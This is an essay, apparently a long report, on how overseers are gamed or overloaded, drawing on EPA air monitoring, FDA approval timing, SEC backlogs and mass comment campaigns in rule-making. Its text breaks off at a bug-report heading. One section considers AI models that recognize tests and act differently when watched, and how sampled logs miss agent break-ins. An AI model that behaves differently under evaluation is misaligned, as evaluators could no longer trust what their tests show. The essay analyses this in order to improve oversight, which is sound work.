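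Continuous measurement eliminates unmonitored days in the schedule, but a monitor can still be switched off, and all the monitors that Mu and colleagues tested were meant to run daily. Live data can also help a company avoid detection. Texas gave one company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after receiving an allegation of this kind.

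Where daily measurement is impractical, the EPA could make the sampling days unpredictable. But local staff must know the dates because someone has to visit each filter site, and Zou doubts that they would keep a random schedule secret from polluters. Instead, the EPA stopped posting the calendar in December 2024. It still sends the calendar to state and local agencies, which issued extra warnings on monitored days. The change may keep some factories from timing their emissions, but the agencies can still time their warnings.

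**A second measurement** that the local agency does not control can reveal both kinds of gaming. Satellites can't replace ground monitors, because they cannot detect particles beneath clouds or measure how high particles are. They can show which sites to inspect, and the EPA agreed to build a screening tool for this by 30 January 2026. That month, in Federal News Network's *Does your air quality data tell the whole story?* (2026), an official from the Inspector General's office could not say whether the EPA was using such tools. The EPA had tried something similar in 2022, when its analysts found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites had more missing data on high-pollution days than on other days.

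Outsiders who take measurements also have to remain independent. China's central government took pollution monitoring stations away from local governments and gave them to private firms it chose. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that local governments then bought significantly more from the firms assigned to monitor them.

**Charging for missing data** is perhaps the cleverest remedy. Under the EPA's Acid Rain Program, power plants must measure their sulfur dioxide continuously and hold one tradable allowance for every ton they emit. When readings are missing, the plant must fill the gap with substitute values, which rise as its monitoring record gets worse. The table simplifies the rule in force in August 2026, from *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations.

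| Hours with valid readings | Value the plant must report for a missing hour |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | Gaps up to 24 hours: the average of the hours just before and after. Longer gaps: that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | The same, but the short gap ends at 8 hours and the percentile rises to the 95th |
| 80% to 90% | The highest reading in the last 720 valid hours |
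| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could produce |

A plant with a poor record therefore has to buy allowances for pollution it may never have emitted, which gives it a reason to repair its monitor quickly. Regulators also don't have to establish intent, since a deliberate shutdown costs the plant as much as a genuine fault. The rule leaves a small loophole, because a plant with an excellent record could switch its monitor off for a few dirty hours and report values based on the cleaner hours on either side. But if it did this often, its share of valid hours would fall and the substitute values would rise.

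Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, who worked at the EPA, report a compliance rate of about 99 percent in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* (2006). The program had other strong features, so this rate can't be attributed to the missing-data rule alone. Fines were automatic and far higher than the price of complying. In 2004 the owners of four generating units paid about $1.4 million for 465 tons of excess emissions, when allowances would have cost them $139,500. The EPA also gave plants software to check their reports before submitting them, but it kept secret the statistical tests it used to choose plants for inspection, and it audited others at random.

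Applying the same rule to county monitors would be harsh on an agency whose equipment really had failed. Mu and colleagues propose a milder version that estimates the missing value from other monitors within 20 miles, giving more weight to closer ones. Only 39 percent of the missing days had a monitor within that distance. At the flagged sites, about 23 percent of the missing days that could be estimated had estimates above 15 micrograms.

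### Applying this to AI tests

More frequent visits and unannounced dates would help against an AI developer that tightens its safeguards for an inspection, but would help less against a model that can recognize a test from its contents. For such a model, evaluators would have to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary work or examine a sample of that work.

They could then look for a gap, as Zou did, by comparing the model's conduct in tests with its conduct in normal use. This comparison would be harder to interpret than Zou's, because a safety test usually involves a different and more tempting task, whereas a sampling day differs from the next day only in being monitored. A developer could run a more comparable experiment by taking ordinary tasks and telling the model at random that someone is or is not watching.

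AI systems also have no equivalent of satellite monitoring. Most records of what a model did belong to its developer, much as a local agency controls its own air monitors. That makes the Acid Rain rule attractive. A regulator could count a skipped test as failed, or require a developer to make a pessimistic assumption about any period without logs. It could apply this rule to the contractor exchanges that Anthropic did not log. But the EPA knows how many hours a power plant ran, so it can tell when a reading is missing. An AI regulator would first have to specify which tests and logs should exist, and it would need some equivalent of the highest possible emission to substitute for missing data.

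The annual limit on particles applies to an average, which can be estimated well by sampling one day in six, as long as polluters don't adjust to the schedule. A single break-in by an AI agent can do serious harm, and an overseer who examines one run in six will miss most break-ins even if nobody is hiding anything. Complete records are therefore more important for agents than for air quality. They are also much harder to review, since an air monitor produces one number an hour and an agent may produce pages of text and code.

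## Drug and securities regulators under heavy workloads

An application to sell a new drug can run to 100,000 pages of laboratory results, clinical trials and manufacturing methods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives 100 to 150 of these applications a year. Its reviewers decide whether to approve each drug and, if so, at what dose, for which conditions and with what warnings. If they hurry, they may approve a dangerous drug or leave an important warning off a useful one. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found signs of hurry at the same points in the calendar every year.

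### Drug approvals in December

The sample covered 3,312 US approvals between January 1980 and September 2016, and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to June 2014. December had 15 percent of approvals in the US and 21 percent in the other countries, compared with the roughly 8 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Regulators also approved about 50 percent more drugs in the last third of a month than in either of the other two thirds. US approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving. Approvals also rose before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but not in the US.

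No official deadline explains this pattern. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary application within ten months and on a priority one within six. Each period starts when the application arrives, and agencies in other countries have different targets, so the deadlines have no reason to all fall in December. An annual quota would not explain it either, because the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a holiday or a new year. The December surge was largest in years when regulators had approved few drugs in the earlier months.

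To see whether the drugs were less safe, they counted the reports of adverse effects that doctors, patients and manufacturers had sent to the US and EU databases. They compared drugs that treat the same disease and were approved in the same year. In the table, "weak" marks differences that are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent.

| Time of approval | Adverse-effect reports in the US | Adverse-effect reports in the EU |
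|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more (weak) | 18% more |
| Last third of a month | 24% more | 8% more (weak) |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer (weak) |

Drugs approved in December also had about 10 percent more reports each in years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher.

The number of adverse-effect reports is a poor measure of a drug's safety. A safe drug that millions of people take can generate more reports than a dangerous one that few people take. Many adverse effects go unreported, and a report records a suspicion that may be wrong. For the US drugs, the December difference remained after Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the number of prescriptions and for priority status. December drugs were also no more novel than others in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body, which counts against the idea that regulators save their hardest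 cases for the end of the year.

One check in the paper's appendix gives reason to doubt that hurry caused the harm. Lunar New Year should not affect the FDA's workload, so drugs approved in the week before it should have typical numbers of reports. Their total number of reports was typical, but they had about two-thirds more reports of deaths than other drugs, a statistically significant difference. Something other than hurry can evidently produce differences of this size. The US figure for Thanksgiving, which comes from a single week in each year, also seems too large for hurry alone to explain. The surge in approvals is well established, but the harm from it is much less certain. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they attribute all the extra reports to rushed review and leave out any patients who benefited from a quicker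 decision.

A drug maker that knew about the December surge could have tried to exploit it by submitting a doubtful ordinary application in February or a doubtful priority one in June. Cohen and colleagues used 1,890 US application dates, from 1998 onward, to work out when each decision was due. They found no bunching of due dates in December, and the drugs due then had no more adverse-effect reports than the rest. The companies did not time their submissions to take advantage of the surge, which came from the regulators themselves.

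The application dates were available only for drugs that the FDA approved, so the test would miss a weak application that a company timed for December but the FDA rejected. Companies may also have been unable to predict the decision date closely enough to target December. Healio (2017) reported on a study by Downing and colleagues of 222 new drugs, in which the middle half of reviews took between 203 and 485 days. A company applying in mid-February could therefore expect a decision any time from September to the following June. Holding back an application also delays sales, which could cost the company more than a lenient review is worth.

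### Official deadlines and the dispute about safety

The FDA's ten-month and six-month targets come from a 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees to help fund reviews and the agency commits to timely decisions. Approvals then bunched just before the targets. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to cause serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a serious problem if the FDA gave it a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a label, or if it left the market.

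The FDA found errors in the study's data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but replied that the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". Originally, 14 percent of the drugs approved near the deadline had serious problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. After the corrections, the rates were 15 percent of 88 drugs and 5 percent of 226. Those are about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could change the result considerably.

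Schick, Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, later challenged a larger study that Carpenter had published with other colleagues in 2012. After they corrected what they called clear errors in the data and added other factors that might affect safety, such as how serious the disease is, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA accepts more risk in priority drugs because they treat more serious conditions, as RAPS explains. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. That is reassuring about the law as a whole, but it does not show whether drugs approved near a deadline are worse than others.

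The study by Downing and colleagues supports Carpenter's side. It followed drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years and counted 123 safety events, including official safety announcements as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. Drugs approved near their deadline had 1.9 times the rate of such events, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than others, so a short review is not dangerous in itself. The FDA may approve the clear cases quickly and argue over the doubtful ones until the deadline. If so, the near-deadline drugs would have been riskier whatever the deadline was.

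The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether another month would have led to a better decision on the same drug. Cohen's calendar dates are more useful than official deadlines for answering this, because a difficult application takes longer and so comes closer to its deadline, but there is no obvious reason for it to be decided just before Thanksgiving.

### Busy offices at the Securities and Exchange Commission

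The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has two groups of staff who check what companies tell investors. Filing reviewers read companies' reports and send *comment letters* asking the companies to explain or correct something. Enforcement staff investigate suspected violations and can seek penalties. Researchers have studied both groups under heavy workloads and reached different conclusions about whether serious cases suffer.

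Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, studied the SEC's enforcement offices. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, but they used a new dataset of opening and closing dates for completed investigations to calculate how many cases each office had open at any time. They then looked at what happened after a company issued a restatement, a correction to its published accounts. Restatements often draw the SEC's attention because the original error may have been deliberate.

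*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations*, the researchers' summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that an office was 10.4 percent less likely to investigate a restatement when its backlog was one standard deviation above average. If it did investigate, the case took longer, and a similar increase in backlog made enforcement action 19.4 percent less likely. When the SEC did act, penalties were smaller.

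The backlog affected some cases more than others. Busy offices were just as likely to investigate when the company had misreported its revenue or when its executives had sold many shares before the correction. Both are stated priorities of the SEC. Preventing large losses to investors is also a priority, but busy offices were less likely to investigate the restatements that had cost shareholders the most. They were also less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. There was modest evidence that companies that escaped investigation at busy times later had less reliable accounts and lower share returns.

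*How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2020) examines the SEC staff who review company filings. More than 70 percent of companies end their financial year in December, so most annual reports arrive in the same season. At busy times the reviewers wrote fewer comment letters and took longer to send them, but they concentrated on the most severe failures to disclose. Gunny and Hermis found no evidence that the reviewers missed more serious problems.

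The time a serious case takes probably explains part of the difference. Investigations of the largest shareholder losses took especially long when an office was busy. A 2019 version of the study by Bonsall and colleagues also found that busy offices avoided complex restatements and larger companies. An office with little time may finish more cases by taking two simple ones instead of a difficult one, even if the difficult one matters more. A filing reviewer faces less of this trade-off, since a letter about a serious omission need not take much longer than a letter about a trivial one.

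Filing reviewers also know when their busy season will start and that it will end, so they can postpone less urgent work, whereas an enforcement backlog can last as long as the investigations in it. *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2020) provides the best evidence that predictability matters. It covers the same filing reviewers, who also check documents for share offerings and mergers, which arrive in waves that are hard to predict. During unusually large waves, the reviewers' letters about companies' regular reports got worse, and investors were less well informed afterwards.

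The law also requires a review of every company's filings at least once every three years, so a company that the filing reviewers skip in one busy season will come up again. Enforcement staff have no similar duty to return to a restatement. Gunny and Hermis's result is reassuring but limited, because no study can count serious problems that busy reviewers missed and nobody discovered later.

None of these three studies shows companies overloading the SEC on purpose. Because investigations are secret, a company would have difficulty knowing which office had a backlog. The waves of offerings and mergers do flood staff with more work than they can handle, but the companies are presumably responding to the market.

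### Triage by severity

Both SEC studies suggest that an overloaded overseer should decide in advance which cases come first. Otherwise staff may choose the cases that are easiest to finish. The priorities also have to account for how long each case takes. If a large loss takes three times as long to investigate as a small one, an office that measures its work by the number of cases completed will always have a reason to postpone the larger case.

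The law lists six factors for filing reviewers to consider when they decide which companies to review more often than the three-year minimum, including a recent restatement, a volatile share price and a very large market value. But the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) found that the internal guidance covered only market value and had been a draft since 2017. Only one of the nine offices that review filings consistently recorded why it had picked a company. Without those records, it is hard to tell whether reviewers are choosing the riskiest companies or the most convenient ones.

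The SEC does not publish its detailed selection criteria because companies could use them to avoid review, but it can record its reasons internally without losing that protection. The Inspector General also advised the filing review program to consider planning what to drop if it lost many staff or its workload grew sharply. The program reviews more than 7,400 companies, and Bloomberg Government's *SEC Staff Cuts Threaten Company Filing Reviews, Watchdog Says* (2025) reported that it had lost 27 of its 299 employees in about six months. *SEC Review* (2025) describes research by law professors who found a steep fall in comment letters that year and longer delays, which they blamed on the staff cuts.

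Triage doesn't give staff more time. Bonsall and colleagues suggest that the SEC move investigators between offices when one has a large backlog, and that those who set its budget consider paying for spare staff. The findings on unexpected waves suggest that an agency without spare staff will do worse work when a wave arrives, even if such staff look wasteful in a quiet month.

### Spreading decisions out and reviewing them again

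Cohen and colleagues propose limiting how many drugs a regulator can approve in one month, for example to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Based on their own figures, this would probably do little in the US. December accounts for 15 percent of the year's approvals there, which is 1.95 times the average for the other months, so a typical December would fall just within the limit. The limit would matter more in the other countries, where December had almost three times the average. A stricter limit could affect the US too, but it would hold back some drugs that reviewers had examined properly, and it might only move the rush to November.

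Changing what makes reviewers rush may work better. Cohen and colleagues suspect that regulators lean toward approval because people judge them by the number of drugs they approve, which is visible immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. The SEC's enforcement staff show a similar pattern in September, the last month of the agency's financial year. Donelson, Kubic and Toynbee, in *The SEC's September Enforcement Spike* (2022), examined more than 12,000 cases from 2000 to 2020 and found that the SEC filed 17 percent of them in September, about twice the monthly average.

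The September cases were simpler. Dunshee (2023), in *SEC Enforcement's "September Spike"*, quotes the published version of the study, which found that these cases were about 11 percent less likely to include a fraud allegation. Companies that settled in September paid about $132,000 less, when the average sanction was $270,000. *Securities Watchdogs Bark More, Bite Less*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that the spike was bigger in years when the SEC was behind its total for the previous year, and that SEC lawyers told the researchers the agency uses that total as a benchmark. A company under investigation could exploit this more easily than drug makers could exploit December, because the date is certain and a defendant can hold out for a better offer as it approaches. The study doesn't show that defendants do so. An agency could weaken its incentive to pursue simple cases by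 reporting results that reflect the difficulty of cases as well as their number.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a "holding tank" for drugs that a regulator approves at the end of a month or year or just before a long holiday. Some or all of these drugs would get one more review after the rush, perhaps in early January, before going on sale. This addresses the risk more directly than a monthly limit, but the FDA would have to use it sparingly. The last third of each month accounts for about 42 percent of US approvals, so reviewing all of those again would create a new backlog. Restricting the second review to December approvals would cover about 15 percent. A different team should do the second review, since the first may be reluctant to find fault with its own decision.

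### When the review period runs out

Every review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the reviewers haven't finished. For new drugs, the FDA's targets are not binding, and a company cannot sell a drug until the agency approves it. This protects patients from drugs that haven't been fully checked. Reviewers are still under pressure to finish, because the FDA promised timely decisions in return for fees that provided about half of its $680 million budget for new-drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News. The 2008 study suggested more staff and less rigid deadlines, as MM+M reported.

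US securities law has the opposite default. A company that wants to sell new shares to the public files a registration statement with the SEC, and the statement takes effect 20 days after filing unless the company adds a sentence to delay it (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Implications of Government Shutdown on Securities Transactions*, 2025). Companies almost always add the sentence and wait, even though the rule would seem to reward filing when reviewers are busy. They deal with the SEC repeatedly, and the law firm Manatt describes an attempt to bypass its reviewers as "an aggressive and somewhat hostile tactic".

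Companies began to abandon this custom during the US government shutdown of October and November 2025, when the SEC sent most of its filing reviewers home. They openly left the delaying sentence out of new filings or removed it from earlier ones, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Taking the Plunge* (2025) notes that the SEC's leaders publicly endorsed the method. Companies submitted more than 900 registration statements of all kinds during the shutdown, according to Mondaq's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Guidance Following Government Shutdown* (2025). *Corp Fin Issues Timely Post-Shutdown Guidance* (2025) reported that when the reviewers returned, they let the statements without the delaying sentence take effect after 20 days.

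The SEC kept some control under the automatic route. Dorsey & Whitney (2025) warned companies that the agency could review a statement after it took effect, ask for changes or issue a stop order, and that companies remained liable for fraud. These safeguards make the "goes ahead" default tolerable for shares, because a court can order a company to compensate investors, but they would be a poor substitute for checking a drug before patients take it.

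The default when a review deadline passes also determines who gains from overload. If the product goes ahead, a company can benefit from filing at the busiest moment or submitting more than the reviewers can read. If the product must wait, the same tactic delays the company's own sales. Governments that set a review window for new AI models face the same choice, and a stop order cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. But waiting harms everyone in the queue, including companies that submitted short, clear applications. A regulator could reduce that harm by starting the clock only when an application is complete and readable, and by extending the deadline when a company adds a lot of material late in the review.

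## Mass comments and oversized submissions in US rule-making

US agencies write most of the country's binding federal policy, more than 90 percent by one estimate cited in *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking*. Before adopting a rule, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone, and consider them. If it ignores an important objection, a court may strike the rule down.

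This duty lets interested parties overload an agency in two ways. They can send a huge number of short comments to make a position look popular, or a few enormous ones that only specialists can follow.

### The 2017 net-neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered repealing its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. One person reading a comment a minute would need about 180 years of full-time work to read them all.

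New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in May 2021 after an investigation that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. They were submitted under invented names or the names of real people who had not consented. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fakes, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 50 cents per comment.

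The coalition had hired six lead generators, marketing companies that collect consumers' details. They were supposed to attract real supporters with prizes such as gift cards, but two of them, LCX and Lead ID, each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, as The Independent reported.

About 9.3 million fake comments also supported net neutrality, and roughly 7.7 million of them apparently came from a single college student in California (The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). Because each side had a similar number of fakes, the totals were almost useless as a measure of public opinion, and the 4 million or so genuine comments were hard to find.

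The lead generators Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties in 2021, and LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The total is slightly more than the campaign cost, but the broadband companies paid none of it. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that James found no evidence that they knew of the fraud directly, although they had ignored warning signs. A sponsor that can buy comments for 50 cents each, and isn't penalized if they are fake, has little reason to check them.

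Three of the lead generators had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, and the investigation attributed another million fake comments and 3.5 million fake signatures to this kind of work (Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*). The lead generators clearly committed fraud on purpose, but the broadband campaign was meant to simulate public support, and nothing in the accounts of the report suggests that anyone set out to exhaust the FCC's readers.

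### Comment campaigns in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI lets campaigns avoid the identical wording that gave many older ones away. The best-known suspected case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in southern California. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage a switch to electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

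A Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, used public records to trace the source of the emails. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, openly took credit for the campaign but did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company.

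The headline overstates the evidence on AI. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company had not used AI for these messages, though it offers clients AI tools for personalizing them. Clevinger had earlier described contacting more than half a million people in the region. A campaigner at the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, doubts Clevinger's denial, but nobody has published proof either way.

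There is somewhat better evidence that some people had not agreed to the messages sent in their names. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed the message and three denied any knowledge of it. Even if those five had been a random sample, the share of unauthorized messages could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The agency called the result inconclusive.

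It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the outcome. Agency insiders told the newspaper the emails almost certainly influenced it, and Klink has said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though a consultant has an obvious interest in saying so. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. About 250 people joined the board meeting, some in favor and some against.

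Klink's account shows that the volume was deliberate, whether or not any of the messages were forged. Klink said that the agency's staff were "not used to getting tens of thousands of emails", and that this had helped to turn the tide.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, regulators received letters against a similar rule on gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 came from a software company that uses AI and had been paid by a business group, the Bay Area Council. Ten people named as senders of comments told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, but Green could not establish what the money was for. Twenty-two state and local officials have asked California's attorney general to investigate the campaigns in both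 regions (Sierra Club, *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026). The Sierra Club's press release describes more than 20,000 comments as AI-generated in its subheading, but nobody has proved this for southern California, and the text of the release calls the campaigns only "alleged".

The office of New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analyzed all 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports that about 60 percent were copies of one supportive form letter. The copies came from some 9,000 internet addresses, and most listed out-of-state phone numbers. Another 4,700 comments, mostly opposed, came from 17 addresses. A single computer sent 22 comments in the names of public officials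 and organizations, and several of the officials said they had not authorized them.

Torrez said the letter did not establish who was responsible for any comment or what they intended. Many comments can come from one address for innocent reasons, such as when a campaign group forwards its members' messages. Form letters can also be genuine, but some residents said canvassers for the project had used their names without permission. The investigation continues, and nothing in it so far shows that AI wrote the comments.

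The clearest example of AI-written submissions comes from Ireland and involves no campaign. The Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information handles appeals against public bodies that refuse requests for environmental information. In TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026), the office reports a significant increase in the use of AI in submissions. Staff complained that long appeals contained errors and irrelevant material, which might cause them to miss the actual point. The people appealing presumably wanted the office to understand their cases, but they overloaded it because a long appeal now takes very little effort to produce.

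### Wagner's account of information capture

The law professor Wendy Wagner had described the second kind of flooding long before AI tools made text cheap. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defines *information capture* as using excessive information, and the cost of dealing with it, to gain control over a rule. Older theories of capture assume that a company wins over officials with favors or the promise of a job. Information capture also works on officials who are determined to resist. It proceeds in five steps:

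1. The law requires the agency to consider everything it receives, so staff cannot put a submission aside because it is too long.
2. The sender faces no limit on length and pays none of the agency's reading costs. Courts also encourage excess, because a party that leaves an objection out of its comments may be unable to raise it in a later lawsuit.
3. As the record grows longer and more technical, it costs more to follow. Public-interest groups have small budgets, and they find it hard to explain to donors why a dispute over technical details matters. Some drop out, perhaps halfway through.
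4. The agency loses the opponents who would have pointed out which claims were weak or irrelevant. It now has to sort through the remaining side's material alone.
5. That side can also threaten to sue over any point the agency handles badly. Staff who are short of time may give way on some points, and may even be relieved to let industry draft the text.

A cautious lawyer who includes every argument to protect a client has the same effect as one who hopes to wear out the opposition. Wagner blames the lack of filters, meaning anything that makes senders select and organize their material first, rather than open government itself. Appeal courts limit the pages, margins and font size of legal briefs, and trial judges can exclude repetitive evidence, but agencies that write rules have no equivalent. Herbert Simon made a similar complaint, and Wagner cites his warning against the fallacy that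 more information is better.

Wagner's evidence comes mainly from EPA rules on pollution and toxic substances, including a study with Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of the agency's air-toxics rules. These rules suit the argument because they are highly technical, and because a few companies bear the costs while the benefits are spread across millions of people who may never hear of them. But the same features would discourage public-interest groups even if every submission were short, so their weak participation doesn't show how much damage length does by itself. Wagner accordingly concludes only that lopsided pressure "likely affects at least some of the choices" in a final rule.

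### Replies to the worry about volume

An agency has to answer the significant arguments made during a comment period rather than tally the comments for and against, so a million copies of one argument need only one answer. Most of the 180 years needed to read the net-neutrality docket would have been spent on repetition, much of which software can remove.

*DOCKET* (2026), a dataset for testing AI on federal rule-making, uses a standard method called MinHash. In a typical version, the program breaks each comment into overlapping strings of, say, five words and estimates how many strings two comments share:

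similarity = strings found in both comments ÷ strings found in either.

Two comments count as copies if their similarity is above a chosen threshold. A 100-word letter contains 96 five-word strings. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of their 101 distinct strings, a similarity of 90 percent. Changing ten evenly spaced words reduces the similarity to 32 percent. If a sender changes every fifth word, no strings match, although a human reader would see the same letter.

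According to *DOCKET*'s documentation, campaigns increasingly use paraphrases, shuffled sentences or AI rewrites, which defeat the method. An AI model could instead group comments by meaning, which would handle paraphrases but might also merge a comment containing one new fact with thousands that lack it.

The argument that numbers don't matter is also weaker outside federal agencies. The South Coast board's elected and appointed members can care how many people seem angry even when the law doesn't require them to count comments. In New Mexico the number may have some legal weight, because Torrez asked for a ruling on whether the suspect comments should help determine "significant public interest" in the permit.

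Organized campaigns can also be defended on democratic grounds. *Why Study Public Participation in Bureaucratic Policymaking* argues that if ordinary people have any voice in agency policy, they have it through these campaigns, because influencing national policy takes an organization. A form letter that someone has read and chosen to send is an honest comment. An agency that treated every mass campaign as an attack would silence the people Wagner wants to keep involved.

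One objection to Wagner is that detail is sometimes necessary. A company may need 300 pages of measurements to show that a proposed emission limit is unachievable, and a regulator that refused to read them could write a bad rule. Wagner accepts that the right amount of information is hard to determine and open to dispute, and argues only that some filter is better than none.

### Remedies and their costs to honest participants

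**Identity checks** address forged comments. The South Coast agency is considering a secure comment portal. New Mexico's environment department updated its portal in August 2026 after the fraud reports, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Checking identity at submission, for example with a confirmation link, should work better than writing to the named senders months later. If the South Coast agency had discarded every comment whose named sender didn't reply, it would have lost 167 of the 172 it checked, including any genuine ones.

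Even a quick check will exclude some people who have no email address, and it may deter an employee who wants to criticize an employer's plans. The check is also unnecessary for much of what agencies need from comments. If an anonymous engineer finds an error in an emissions formula, the error is real no matter who found it. Agencies could therefore verify only the comments they intend to count as a sign of public opinion, and read the rest for their arguments.

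Torrez similarly asked the department to set the suspect comments aside and mark them as unverified, and suggested reopening the comment period if nobody could verify the records. Reopening it would be fair to people whose names had been misused, but it would delay the decision. If reopening became routine, anyone could delay a decision by sending obvious fakes.

Grouping duplicates burdens honest participants less, as long as staff can still see how each one differs. Someone who adds a paragraph about a child's asthma to a form letter has contributed something new, and the software should display that paragraph separately. The software also has to handle scanned comments and comments in languages other than English. The *DOCKET* documentation reports lower quality for both, so a program could overlook people who already find it hard to take part.

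**Limits on length** put some of the work back on the sender. In 2026 the Irish office stopped taking appeals by email and now accepts them only by post or through a web form with a word limit. One official pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form, but a colleague thought the form would at least organize the material and make the real point quicker to find. Others worried about accessibility and wanted exceptions for people who are not comfortable with technology.

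In US rule-making, the main difficulty with a page limit is that a coalition can divide its material among its members. Under a 20-page limit, ten trade associations could still send 200 pages between them, while a small charity would have to fit everything into 20. Charging for comments would have a similar bias. The Irish office's €50 fee makes mass appeals expensive, and even a dollar per comment would have tripled the cost of the 8.5 million fake broadband comments. But a fee would also turn away people who have one sincere thing to say.

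A duty to summarize seems better suited to long submissions, because it lets a company send its 300 pages of measurements as long as it also makes them usable. The agency could require a two-page summary that lists each claim, the change requested and the page with the supporting evidence. Congress could bar courts from hearing objections missing from the summary, so that a company couldn't leave out the awkward parts and still use them in a lawsuit. The agency would also have to check a random sample of summaries against the full documents and reject submissions whose summaries were misleading.

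This would burden a local group without a lawyer, which might lose a good objection by listing it badly. An exemption for comments of fewer than, say, ten pages would protect most such groups. Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that procedural rules do less to prevent capture than administrative lawyers tend to assume, which is a further reason to keep the duty simple. A complicated rule about summaries would give well-funded parties something new to litigate.

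Wagner's other proposals try to bring back the missing opponents. Courts could defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had taken part, and less when one side had dominated. An appointed advocate could represent people who cannot afford to follow a long proceeding. These remedies cost public money, but they address a problem that summaries cannot. Even with a clear summary of one side's case, a regulator may have nobody to explain what is wrong with it. The same is true of someone reading a long system card that only its developer fully understands.

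## AI-written bug reports and the people who must check them

Unlike the agencies that write US rules, the maintainers of free software have no legal duty to read what strangers send them. In practice they can't ignore a report of a security flaw, because it may describe a way for criminals to break into millions of computers. AI tools now let almost anyone produce such reports. The best records of the result come from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, estimates that it has thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. He regularly publishes figures on the security reports it receives.

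### From report to fix

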